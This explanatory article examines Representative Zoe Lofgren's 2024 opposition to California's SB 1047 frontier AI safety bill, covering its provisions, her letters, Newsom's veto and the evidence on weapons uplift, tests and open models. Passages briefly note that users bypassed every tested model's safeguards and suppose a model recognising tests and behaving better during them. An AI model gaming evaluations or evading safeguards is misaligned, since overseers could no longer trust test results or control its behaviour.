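# Zoe Lofgren's opposition to California's SB 1047 frontier AI bill

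## Who is Zoe Lofgren, and what was SB 1047?

Zoe Lofgren is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives from San Jose, California. She is the ranking member (the minority party's leader) of the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. In August 2024 she signed three letters against SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill. It would have required companies that train such models to take reasonable care to prevent them from causing or enabling a catastrophe, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon. The California legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September.

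Lofgren liked some parts of the bill and did not oppose AI regulation in general. But she argued that the science of AI safety was too young to support such a law, that the law would damage open-source AI and California's economy, and that Congress should legislate on the subject instead.

### Lofgren's work in Congress

Lofgren, a lawyer by training, has sat in the House since January 1995. Her district includes most of San Jose and other parts of Silicon Valley, and technology law has been one of her main subjects. She opposed the Stop Online Piracy Act, a copyright bill that many internet companies fought, though in 2025 she proposed letting copyright owners ask federal courts to have foreign piracy sites blocked. She supports net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. In 2013 she introduced Aaron's Law, named after the activist Aaron Swartz,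 which would have stopped prosecutors from treating a breach of a website's terms of service as a computer crime. The bill stalled in committee. In 2021 she opposed a set of bipartisan antitrust bills aimed at the biggest technology companies.

Her claim to expertise on AI rests mostly on her work on the Science Committee, where she has been ranking member since 2023. The committee has jurisdiction over AI legislation and most federal research. In their letter to the speaker of the California Assembly, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote that they had helped write the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which they called one of the first federal AI laws. (Anna Eshoo, then a House Democrat from Palo Alto, had earlier served on the same committee.) They also counted fifteen committee hearings since 2019 with AI's risks as a major focus. Lofgren also sits on the Judiciary subcommittee that handles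 courts, intellectual property, AI and the internet, according to Votewiser's *Zoe Lofgren CA Democratic Representative*.

According to Lofgren and Eshoo, the 2020 act led to the AI risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is a US Commerce Department agency, overseen by the Science Committee, that develops measurement methods and technical standards, most of them voluntary for industry. In 2023 the government set up an AI Safety Institute (AISI) at NIST to work on testing advanced models and on guidance about their risks. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider guidance from NIST and the institute, but Lofgren thought that guidance was too undeveloped to build a law on.

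Lofgren won re-election in November 2026 (Aric Sleeper, *Local incumbent Democrats keep their seats in Congress and State Assembly races*). Her party won the House in the same election. The next morning she said she would seek to chair the House Science Committee, and she named "responsible regulations for AI" among her aims (House Science Committee Democrats, *Ranking Member Lofgren Announces She Will Seek Chair of House Science Committee*, 2026). A week after the vote, FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) described her as "poised to lead" the committee from January 2027. She has chaired the House ethics and administration committees but has not chaired the Science Committee.

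### What the bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the enrolled version that both houses passed, would have placed duties on developers of "covered models". These were models whose training used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and required computing power that cost more than $100 million at market prices. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, could create a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset the operation thresholds by regulation, while the dollar thresholds could have risen only with inflation.

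The purpose of all the duties was to prevent "critical harm". The bill defined this as any of the following, where a covered model or a copy or modified version of it caused the harm or materially enabled it:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that a model carried out or gave precise instructions for
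- mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from a model acting with limited human oversight, in conduct that would be a serious crime if a human did it
- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill did not count harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, or harm from a larger piece of software to which the model had not materially contributed.

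Before training a model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers. It also had to write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for the risk of critical harm and when it would shut the model down. Finally, it had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, which critics called a kill switch. A full shutdown covered the training run, as well as the model and its derivatives if the developer controlled them. That limit matters for models that anyone can download.

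Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, but it made that judgment itself, without needing advance approval from the state. It had to send the attorney general a statement of compliance, signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior, within 30 days of first putting the model to use and every year after.

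SB 1047 would have created three outside checks on developers. Starting in 2026, an independent auditor would have examined each developer's compliance every year. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours of learning of them. Such incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers produced by training that make the model work) and a model acting on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Finally, employees and contractors would have been protected from retaliation for taking concerns about critical harm to the attorney general or the state labor commissioner, even when the model was too small to count as a covered model.

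The attorney general could enforce the bill by suing developers. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, that means up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Courts could also award damages and order a company to stop. To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, courts would consider the quality of its protocol, whether it had followed that protocol, and how the developer compared with others making similarly powerful models.

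Two other parts of the bill get less attention. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. A consortium would also have drawn up plans for CalCompute, a public cloud computing cluster meant to widen access to computing for research, preferably within the University of California. The CalCompute plan depended on money from a later state budget.

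### What changed in August 2024

Wiener amended the bill heavily in mid-August, after Lofgren's first letter, so her letters do not all address this text. Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes. Calvin was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. He therefore had an interest in presenting the amendments well, but the enrolled bill matches his account on each main point.

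| Subject | Before the amendments | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" | "Reasonable care", the common standard in injury law |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | The existing Government Operations Agency, with a Board of Frontier Models enlarged from five members to nine |
| Civil penalties on developers | Possible without any harm | Only for actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety |
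| Compliance filings | Certified under penalty of perjury | Statements to the attorney general, with no new criminal liability |
| Fine-tuning | No permanent cost threshold | No duties for anyone who spends less than $10 million |
| Protocols and audit reports | Sent to the Frontier Model Division | Published with redactions; full copies to the attorney general on request |
| Specific tests | Set out before training | Recorded before deployment |
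| Misuse by others | No express limit of this kind | Only harm that the developer's own work caused or materially enabled |

The amendments also removed an explicit mention of full shutdown and deletion as remedies a court could order, but they kept the requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

Ari Kagan, a cosponsor of SB 1047 and cofounder of an AI tools company, told CalMatters (2024) that dropping the Frontier Model Division weakened the bill, though he still wanted it to pass. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged "great improvements" and singled out the public reporting as a positive change, but they still asked the Assembly to reject the bill.

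### The letters, the votes and the veto

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the state Senate first passed it in May. Lofgren wrote to him on 7 August in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She said she rarely contacted the state legislature about bills and had not expected this one to move quickly. She supported CalCompute and whistleblower protections but asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study. The reply, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), is dated 11 August. It is courteous but disputes several of her claims and makes no concessions.

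On 15 August eight California Democrats in the House wrote to Newsom: Lofgren, Eshoo, Nanette Barragán, Ami Bera, Tony Cárdenas, J. Luis Correa, Ro Khanna and Scott Peters. GovTech's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare intervention by members of Congress in a state bill. They sent their letter before the Assembly committee had passed the amended bill, so of the three letters, only the one Lofgren and Eshoo wrote to Assembly speaker Robert Rivas on 19 August responded to the amended text.

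Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, did not sign the letter to Newsom but issued her own statement calling the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Some press coverage suggested an electoral motive, since Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's San Francisco seat. Pelosi denied this on the public radio station KQED. Wiener won the seat in November 2026, defeating Connie Chan, whom Pelosi had endorsed, according to CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*. He and Lofgren will sit in the same House majority from January 2027.

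The legislature passed the bill despite the letters. The Assembly approved it on 28 August, by 49 votes to 15 according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*. The Senate gave final approval the next day, by 29 votes to 9 according to the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Later tallies differ by a vote or so; FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* lists 48 Assembly members in favor. Rivas, who had received Lofgren and Eshoo's letter nine days before the Assembly vote, voted yes.

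Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. Wiener called the veto a setback for "everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations" in *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill* (Office of Senator Scott Wiener). Lofgren praised the decision the same day in *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) and repeated her points that rules on AI risk should rest on empirical data and that the federal government should make them.

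### Newsom's reasons and Lofgren's

The governor agreed with her on the first of those points. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) described AI as "still in its infancy" and said regulation had to rest on "empirical evidence and science". He cited the AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks as an example of the right approach. Like her, he also worried about holding back innovation.

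His main objection, however, was to the bill's use of size as a test. He argued that by covering only the largest and most expensive models, California might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models could prove equally or more dangerous. The bill also took no account of whether a company used its model in a high-risk setting or for something trivial. Lofgren did not make this argument to Wiener or Rivas. In her letter with Eshoo, she objected to the focus on large firms because, if only a few companies had to comply, they might bend the regulatory process to protect their own position. Newsom did not mention open-source models, which were central to her case.

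Lofgren and Newsom disagreed more about whether the state should wait to act. Lofgren had told Wiener that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties or weapons from advanced models, and that the bill neglected harms already happening, such as discrimination and deepfakes. Newsom said he agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve.

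Newsom also rejected the view that California had no role in regulating AI's national security implications. He wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. Lofgren and Eshoo, by contrast, had told Rivas that states should defer to federal legislators on this subject. Lofgren got the veto she wanted, but Newsom's reasons did not rule out another state law on the same subject.

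Nothing in the public statements around the veto shows that Lofgren's letters influenced Newsom. He named no member of Congress in his message, and she claimed no credit in hers. However, one phrase they share is suggestive. Lofgren told Wiener on 7 August that she supported AI governance to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", and Newsom used the same words about the AI Safety Institute's guidance. His staff may have taken the phrase from her letter, or both may have picked it up from the wider debate. It is weak evidence either way, and Newsom had heard similar arguments from many other people, including the bill's opponents in industry.

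## Was the science too immature for a law?

Lofgren criticized the quality of AI safety research two months before Wiener introduced SB 1047. On 14 December 2023, she and Frank Lucas, the Oklahoma Republican who then chaired the House Science Committee, wrote to NIST's director, Laurie Locascio, about the new AI Safety Institute. Four subcommittee leaders also signed: Democrats Haley Stevens and Valerie Foushee, and Republicans Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte. The institute planned to fund research by outside groups, and the six members wanted NIST to choose those groups openly and hold them to normal scientific standards.

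The Science Committee leaders had a low opinion of AI safety research. The Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023) quotes them calling its findings "often self-referential" and saying the work lacked the quality that comes from answering expert criticism. They also saw "significant disagreement within the AI safety field of scope, taxonomies, and definitions". They wrote that good evaluations could take years to build and that NIST should not rush. According to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST’s new AI grant funding*, they did not want public money to go to research that used invalid methods or that companies kept secret.

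*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a news report, describes the dispute that led to the letter. Lucas's spokesperson said NIST staff had told the committee on 2 November that the agency meant to fund two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST then left the plan out of a public listening session on 17 November and a briefing for congressional staff on 11 December. The members named neither group. Two anonymous sources told the reporter that one was RAND, a think tank whose senior staff had contributed heavily to President Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on catastrophic risks. The members' footnotes cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work without academic peer review. But Lucas's spokesperson would not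 confirm RAND's involvement, and Lofgren's declined to comment. NIST responded that it was "exploring options for a competitive process" and had made no decisions.

Lofgren still wanted the government to work on the subject. In February 2024 she joined a request for an extra $10 million for the institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024).

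Six months later, Lofgren and Eshoo repeated the sentence about scope, taxonomies and definitions word for word in their letter to Rivas. In 2023 it had been a reason for NIST to spend research money carefully, but they used it to support a much bigger conclusion, that there was no evidentiary basis for "such a restrictive law at this time".

### Legal duties without settled tests

Lofgren set out the argument most fully in her letter to Wiener of 7 August, published by House Science Committee Democrats. It runs roughly as follows:

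1. SB 1047 would make developers responsible for judging whether a model could cause a critical harm.
2. To make that judgment with confidence, a developer needs standardized evaluations.
3. Those evaluations did not exist, and neither did the NIST and industry guidance on which, she said, the bill based liability.
4. The bill might therefore fail to protect the public, whatever its intentions.

Wiener replied on 11 August, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, that NIST had just issued a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The largest developers had also promised the White House and a summit in Seoul that they would do the kind of testing the bill required. Because the bill referred to NIST guidance and industry practice instead of specifying the tests itself, its requirements could change with the science. He argued that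 if legislators waited for standards to become completely clear, they would never legislate.

Lofgren was right that final guidance did not exist. Draft guidance did not amount to a standard, and a company's promise to run tests does not show that the tests can detect danger. But her third premise overstated how much the bill depended on official guidance. Developers would only have had to consider that guidance, and courts would have judged them on whether they took reasonable care. Courts apply that kind of standard in many fields where no agency has written specific rules. A developer could have met it with imperfect tests, though it would have had trouble knowing in advance how much testing was enough. Lofgren's objection was stronger against the text she first read, which required "reasonable assurance".

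In his last point, Wiener also argued against a stronger position than Lofgren's, since she had not asked for complete clarity. But she did not tell him or Rivas how much evidence would be enough or who would decide, so her position is hard to distinguish from a call for indefinite delay.

Some eminent researchers thought there was already enough evidence to act. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, dated the same day as Lofgren's letter. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell are computer scientists, and Lawrence Lessig is a law professor. They were worried mainly about the next generation of models, so evidence about the models of 2024 could only partly address their concerns.

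### Hypothetical and demonstrated harms

Her other scientific argument was that the bill put hypothetical catastrophes ahead of harms that were already demonstrable. She listed discrimination, deepfakes, misinformation, environmental damage and job losses. She assumed that a law should start with the harms supported by evidence, and concluded that this one would do little about the problems Californians already had. Lofgren and Eshoo later added scams to the list. To stop people from building weapons with a model's help, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools that weapon makers need. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), from a coalition of the bill's opponents, contains a related complaint that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

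Wiener rejected the word "hypothetical", writing that the bill was about threats such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system, not "Terminator" scenarios. OpenAI and Anthropic had both identified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons as a potential threat from their models, and NIST recommended testing for it. He also cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens.

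As for the other harms, Wiener explained that California's legislature usually takes up proposals one at a time, whereas Congress often combines them in a large package. He listed nine other pending AI bills. One would extend the crime of "revenge porn" to deepfakes, two dealt with deceptive election material, and another would require impact assessments for automated decision tools. He wrote that about 30 of the session's more than 50 AI bills were still under consideration, and that some of the companies fighting SB 1047 opposed those bills too.

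This is a good answer to the complaint about priorities, because a legislature can pass more than one bill. But it is incomplete, since none of the nine bills dealt with job losses or environmental damage.

The question of evidence depends largely on what "demonstrable" means. If a risk is demonstrable only after the harm has happened, no law could aim to prevent a first catastrophe. If it is enough for tests to show that a model could help cause the harm, everything depends on the tests, which Lofgren had just argued were too immature to trust. Her criticism of the tests therefore weakens her argument about evidence, because the less reliable the tests are, the less anyone can conclude from their failure to find a danger.

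### Do her scientific sources support her?

Lofgren cited Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, for her statement that there was little evidence of catastrophic harm. They asked the narrower question of how much risk models with downloadable weights add compared with closed models or existing technology such as web search, which they call the marginal risk. They examined seven studies of different kinds of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They added that an incomplete analysis is not necessarily wrong. But it cannot show, on its own, that open models have made the world more dangerous.

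So the paper supports "little scientific evidence" if that means nobody had done convincing research, but it doesn't show that the risk was low. SB 1047 also covered closed models, which Kapoor and colleagues used mainly as a point of comparison. They also set aside scenarios in which AI takes over.

On other points, the paper supports her position more than her one-line citation suggests. Kapoor and colleagues mention two studies in which language models did not give significantly better access than the internet to the information needed for a biological attack. They judged that open models already added considerable risk of nonconsensual sexual images, which fits her view of demonstrated harms. They also took a position close to hers in recommending that policymakers consider further intervention if research reduced the uncertainty and showed a significant added risk.

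The second citation is much weaker. In a footnote about disagreement within AI safety, Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had "debunked" a report that found "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. The second phrase comes from the title of a 2023 Microsoft Research paper on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023), the analysis they cited, does not test GPT-4 or cite the Microsoft paper.

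What Schaeffer and colleagues examined was the claim that abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably as models grow. Suppose a model has to produce an answer of *L* tokens (small units of text, such as digits) and gets each one right with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer is about *p* to the power *L*, while the average number of wrong tokens is about *L*(1 − *p*). For a five-token answer this gives:

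| Chance of getting each token right | Chance that all five are right | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |

The underlying skill improves steadily and the number of errors falls steadily, but a researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers will see almost no improvement and then a jump.

Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in the GPT-3 family's arithmetic. The jumps disappeared when they counted errors, and with more test questions even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92 percent of the emergent abilities that another researcher had listed appeared under two all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues also made image models appear to have emergent abilities by choosing a suitable metric.

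This is good evidence that a choice of metric can mislead people, which supports Lofgren's broader point about immature measurement. It doesn't show that the abilities are unreal, and Schaeffer and colleagues state that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. "Debunked" is also too strong for the narrower claim they tested. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes the debate as continuing, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the suddenness "contested".

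Using the result to play down catastrophic risk has another problem. Someone who gets only four of the five steps in making a weapon right has no weapon, so the all-or-nothing measure may be the relevant one here. If the underlying skill does improve smoothly, careful testing might give warning before a model becomes dangerous, which is a reason to test.

### What later evidence shows about weapons

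The best experiment on Lofgren's side is a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks in a real laboratory, working alone on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet. The rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters for dangerous requests) switched off.

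Only 4 of the 77 people with access to AI completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. The AI models had beaten experts on written biology tests, but both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

The trial could not have detected a modest difference in completion because so few people finished. On cell culture, 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (success less likely with AI) to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked.

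Evidence from developers and government testers points the other way. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on the British government's research on more than 30 advanced systems. According to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), the institute found that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, and that users could still get around the safeguards of every model tested. Given Hong's trial, expert-level answers are weaker evidence of practical danger than they seem. But the trial tested novices using models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about trained scientists using the models of late 2026.

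Anthropic has become steadily more worried about its own models. In 2025 it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would meaningfully help someone seeking such weapons, so it released the model with stronger safeguards, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). In July 2026 it treated Claude Opus 5 as having reached the lower of its two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns making existing weapons. Anthropic judged that another 2026 model, Claude Mythos 5, fell short of the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

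These are a company's judgments about its own products, and it treats a model as dangerous partly as a precaution. They also do not describe an actual attack. Still, Lofgren's description of the risk as hypothetical is harder to defend in 2026 than it was in 2024, at least when the attackers are experts or well funded. The best direct evidence on novices still supports her view.

### Are the tests any better?

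Her complaint about evaluations has held up better. Hong and colleagues found a gap between written tests and laboratory work, which is the kind of problem she described. Judgments about the most dangerous abilities also still depend heavily on human experts. MCNAIR's outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, notes that Anthropic depended on human-intensive evaluations when it decided that this model had not reached the higher threshold. Such evaluations are slow and would be hard for a regulator or auditor to repeat.

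Testing could also become less reliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that safety increasingly depends on people's ability to oversee AI systems, including by auditing models before release, and examines how that oversight could get worse. For example, if a model recognized a test and behaved better during it, good results would reveal less about what it does in ordinary use.

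Developers have nonetheless shown they can make the kind of judgment SB 1047 asked for. Anthropic tests its models against stated thresholds, publishes its conclusions and says how unsure it is, though it cannot "confirm with confidence", in Lofgren's phrase.

### Delay or precaution?

Both sides could accept that the tests were poor and still disagree about whether the bill was worth its cost. Roughly, a safety law is worth its cost when *p* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance of a catastrophe without the law, *r* is the share of that chance the law removes, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the law's cost.

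Poor tests make *r* smaller, because a test that misses dangerous abilities prevents little harm and may give false reassurance. Lofgren favored delay for this reason and because she thought *C* was high. Poor tests also leave *p* uncertain. If *H* is very large, even a small *p* can justify some expense, so a test that cannot rule out danger is a reason for safeguards. Anthropic reasoned this way about Claude Opus 4. But a company can reverse such a decision more easily than a legislature can repeal a law, so the example does not settle whether a state should do the same.

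Delay also makes more sense if better evidence will arrive soon without a law. Developers were already running tests voluntarily in 2024, but Wiener did not think the public should have to rely on voluntary testing. SB 1047 would itself have produced some evidence through test records, published protocols and incident reports. These are useful even when the tests are crude, because outsiders can learn from the tests' failures. Lofgren and Eshoo welcomed the public reporting for much the same reason, writing that it would make frontier systems and "their true risks" more transparent. Their argument that the science was immature is strongest against the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, because the decision to release a model depended directly on what the tests could detect.

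## Would the bill have harmed open-source AI and California's economy?

SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk would have mattered most to companies that publish a model's weights. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers or add safeguards to it later, but it cannot recall weights that others have downloaded. Lofgren thought the bill would lead companies to stop publishing weights, and that this would hurt small firms, researchers and California's economy.

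Lofgren wrote to Wiener on 7 August 2024, in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its model, and that developers' "natural response" would be to stop releasing open models. She argued that this would hurt small companies, which get many of their advanced models from larger ones. Twelve days later, she and Eshoo added that the bill could entrench the largest AI companies by making it harder for small ones to compete.

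Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, made a similar argument in *Fortune* the day before Lofgren's first letter. According to the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, Li warned of a "death knell" for academic AI because students learn by studying models they can download. Researchers at Stanford, the University of Southern California and seven University of California campuses signed a statement that also predicted the bill would discourage open releases.

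### Liability for other people's changes

Lofgren's claim about liability was broadly right for the bill she had read, the version dated 3 July (LegiScan, *Bill Texts*, 2024). According to the law firm Foley (2024), that version required a developer to have reasonable safeguards to prevent others from using its model, or a modified version, to cause a critical harm. The developer was also responsible for versions that other people had fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations, a limit equal to nearly a third of the computing that made a model "covered".

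The Assembly's own analysts doubted that a developer could do this. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), a June analysis that otherwise strongly defends the bill, cites leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI had said that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, about one 65-millionth of that amount. A developer would therefore have had to anticipate a huge range of possible changes to its model, and the analysis concludes that "it is not clear that this is possible."

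But the liability was narrower than Lofgren's letter suggests. It concerned critical harms, so a developer would not have been liable under SB 1047 if someone used its model to run ordinary scams. In the joint letter to Newsom, members of Congress went further and objected that developers could not "completely control what end users do with their products", according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024), but no version of the bill required complete control. Calvin explained that, after the August amendments, the original developer would not have been liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch.

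### Two firms fine-tune the same model

Sunny Gandhi replied to the members of Congress in *Setting the Record Straight* on behalf of Encode Justice, a cosponsor of the bill. He was only partly right when he wrote that responsibility for an open model's safety would pass to another developer if that developer spent more than $10 million fine-tuning it.

Under the enrolled bill published by the California Legislature, a firm that fine-tuned a model became a "developer" only if it passed two thresholds, $10 million and 3 × 10^25 operations. Foley estimated in 2024 that 10^26 operations cost about $100 million, so 3 × 10^25 would have cost about $30 million. At that price, if a company had spent $150 million on computing to train a model and then published the weights, a firm that spent $12 million fine-tuning it would have had no duties under the bill.

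| Fine-tuning cost | Operations | What the fine-tuning firm owed | What the original developer owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million, at 2024 prices | 2 × 10^24 | Nothing | All the duties for its own model, including tests of how others might modify it |
| $12 million, at 2024 prices | 1.2 × 10^25 | Nothing | The same duties, plus reasonable care over the modified version |
| $12 million, if computing cost a third as much | 3.6 × 10^25 | All the duties of a developer, for a new covered model | The duties for its own model, including tests of whether others could use it to create a dangerous new one |

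Even in the last case, the original developer would have had some responsibility, so Gandhi overstated the point by saying that responsibility would rest on the fine-tuner "and not on the original developer". If the original developer had breached its duties and harm or an imminent threat had followed, it could have faced a penalty of up to $15 million, or up to $45 million for a repeat violation.

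The $10 million threshold helped firms that fine-tune models more than the companies that release them. At 2024 prices it would have changed nothing in this example, because neither firm came near the operations threshold already in the July text. As computing became cheaper, or if the state had lowered the operations threshold, it would have kept more fine-tuning firms free of duties and left the original developer responsible for more of those firms' work.

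The bill also seems to contain a drafting mistake. Its definition of a "covered model derivative" includes fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which leaves out the $2 million version. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* (2024) describes a derivative as any copy or modified version, which was presumably the intent. Even read literally, the bill required the original developer to test for the effects of fine-tuning and take reasonable care that its own model did not materially enable a critical harm.

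Part of Lofgren's objection still applies to the amended bill. Someone could change a model's behavior for far less than $2 million, and the original developer would have had to consider that before publishing the weights. If its tests showed that cheap changes could make the model seriously helpful to a weapon maker, it might have had to keep the weights private. Preventing such releases was the bill's purpose. For a model without such abilities, the burden would have been mainly testing, paperwork and legal uncertainty. Lofgren did not estimate how many developers would have stopped publishing because of that burden, and any number would be a guess.

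### Did the evidence favor open models?

Lofgren accepted that the dangers of open models might justify such a precaution, but thought that "current evidence suggests otherwise". She cited a July 2024 report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. As she summarized it, the agency recommended that the government monitor open-weight models for risks but not restrict access to them for now.

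The NTIA's advice, which came from a Democratic administration, supports Lofgren. But it was meant for the models of 2024, and Foley wrote in July 2024 that no existing model had used enough computing to fall under SB 1047. The largest, Google's Gemini Ultra, had used about half the bill's threshold. The bill's test records and incident reports were a form of the monitoring the NTIA recommended, but its ban on some releases went beyond that advice.

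Her historical argument is weaker. She wrote that most of the discoveries behind modern AI came from open source and open science, citing Google's 2017 announcement of the transformer, the design that today's language models are based on. Google published that research openly, but SB 1047 would not have stopped anyone from publishing a new design.

Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect the models. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, open models are easier for independent experts to examine but also easier for bad actors to alter.

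### The "kill switch"

Lofgren told Wiener that the full shutdown requirement would "decimate the ecosystems that spring up around AI models", because no entrepreneur would build a product on a model that its developer could turn off at any time. Li made the same argument.

Wiener replied that the requirement stopped applying once a model left the developer's possession, for example when the developer published its weights. Gandhi agreed, and the Assembly committee had already written in June that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The enrolled bill supports their reading because it limited the requirement to models the developer controlled.

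The June wording was less clear. It covered the shutdown of derivatives only if the developer controlled them, but listed "a covered model" without that limit. Wiener's reading still made more sense, since an unmodified copy counted as a derivative, but people building on open models were understandably worried. Lofgren and Eshoo did not repeat the claim in their letter to Rivas.

Lofgren's argument applies better to models that run on the developer's own servers, but the developers of those models can already cut customers off. SB 1047 would have required them to keep that ability and to write down when they would use it. An entrepreneur who found this intolerable would have had reason to choose an open-weight model instead. The main exception was a customer renting enough computing power to train a covered model, which few startups do. The company renting it out would have needed to be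 able to shut down the machines, even if the customer was running an open model.

### Small firms and large ones

If the largest developers had stopped publishing weights, small firms and universities could still have used existing open models and new ones below the thresholds. But Foley expected models to pass the computing threshold within a year, so the gap between large companies' models and those everyone else could download might have grown quickly.

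Gandhi pointed out that CalCompute would give researchers and open-source developers access to computing power. This access would have been useful, but it is a poor substitute for a finished model that cost more than $100 million to train. Lofgren and Eshoo also noted that CalCompute's funding was unclear.

Their argument about market power is harder to follow, because they worried about the burden on small firms but also objected to exempting them. They criticized the bill's focus on large companies and wanted "pathways for small firms to safely comply with the same requirements as large firms".

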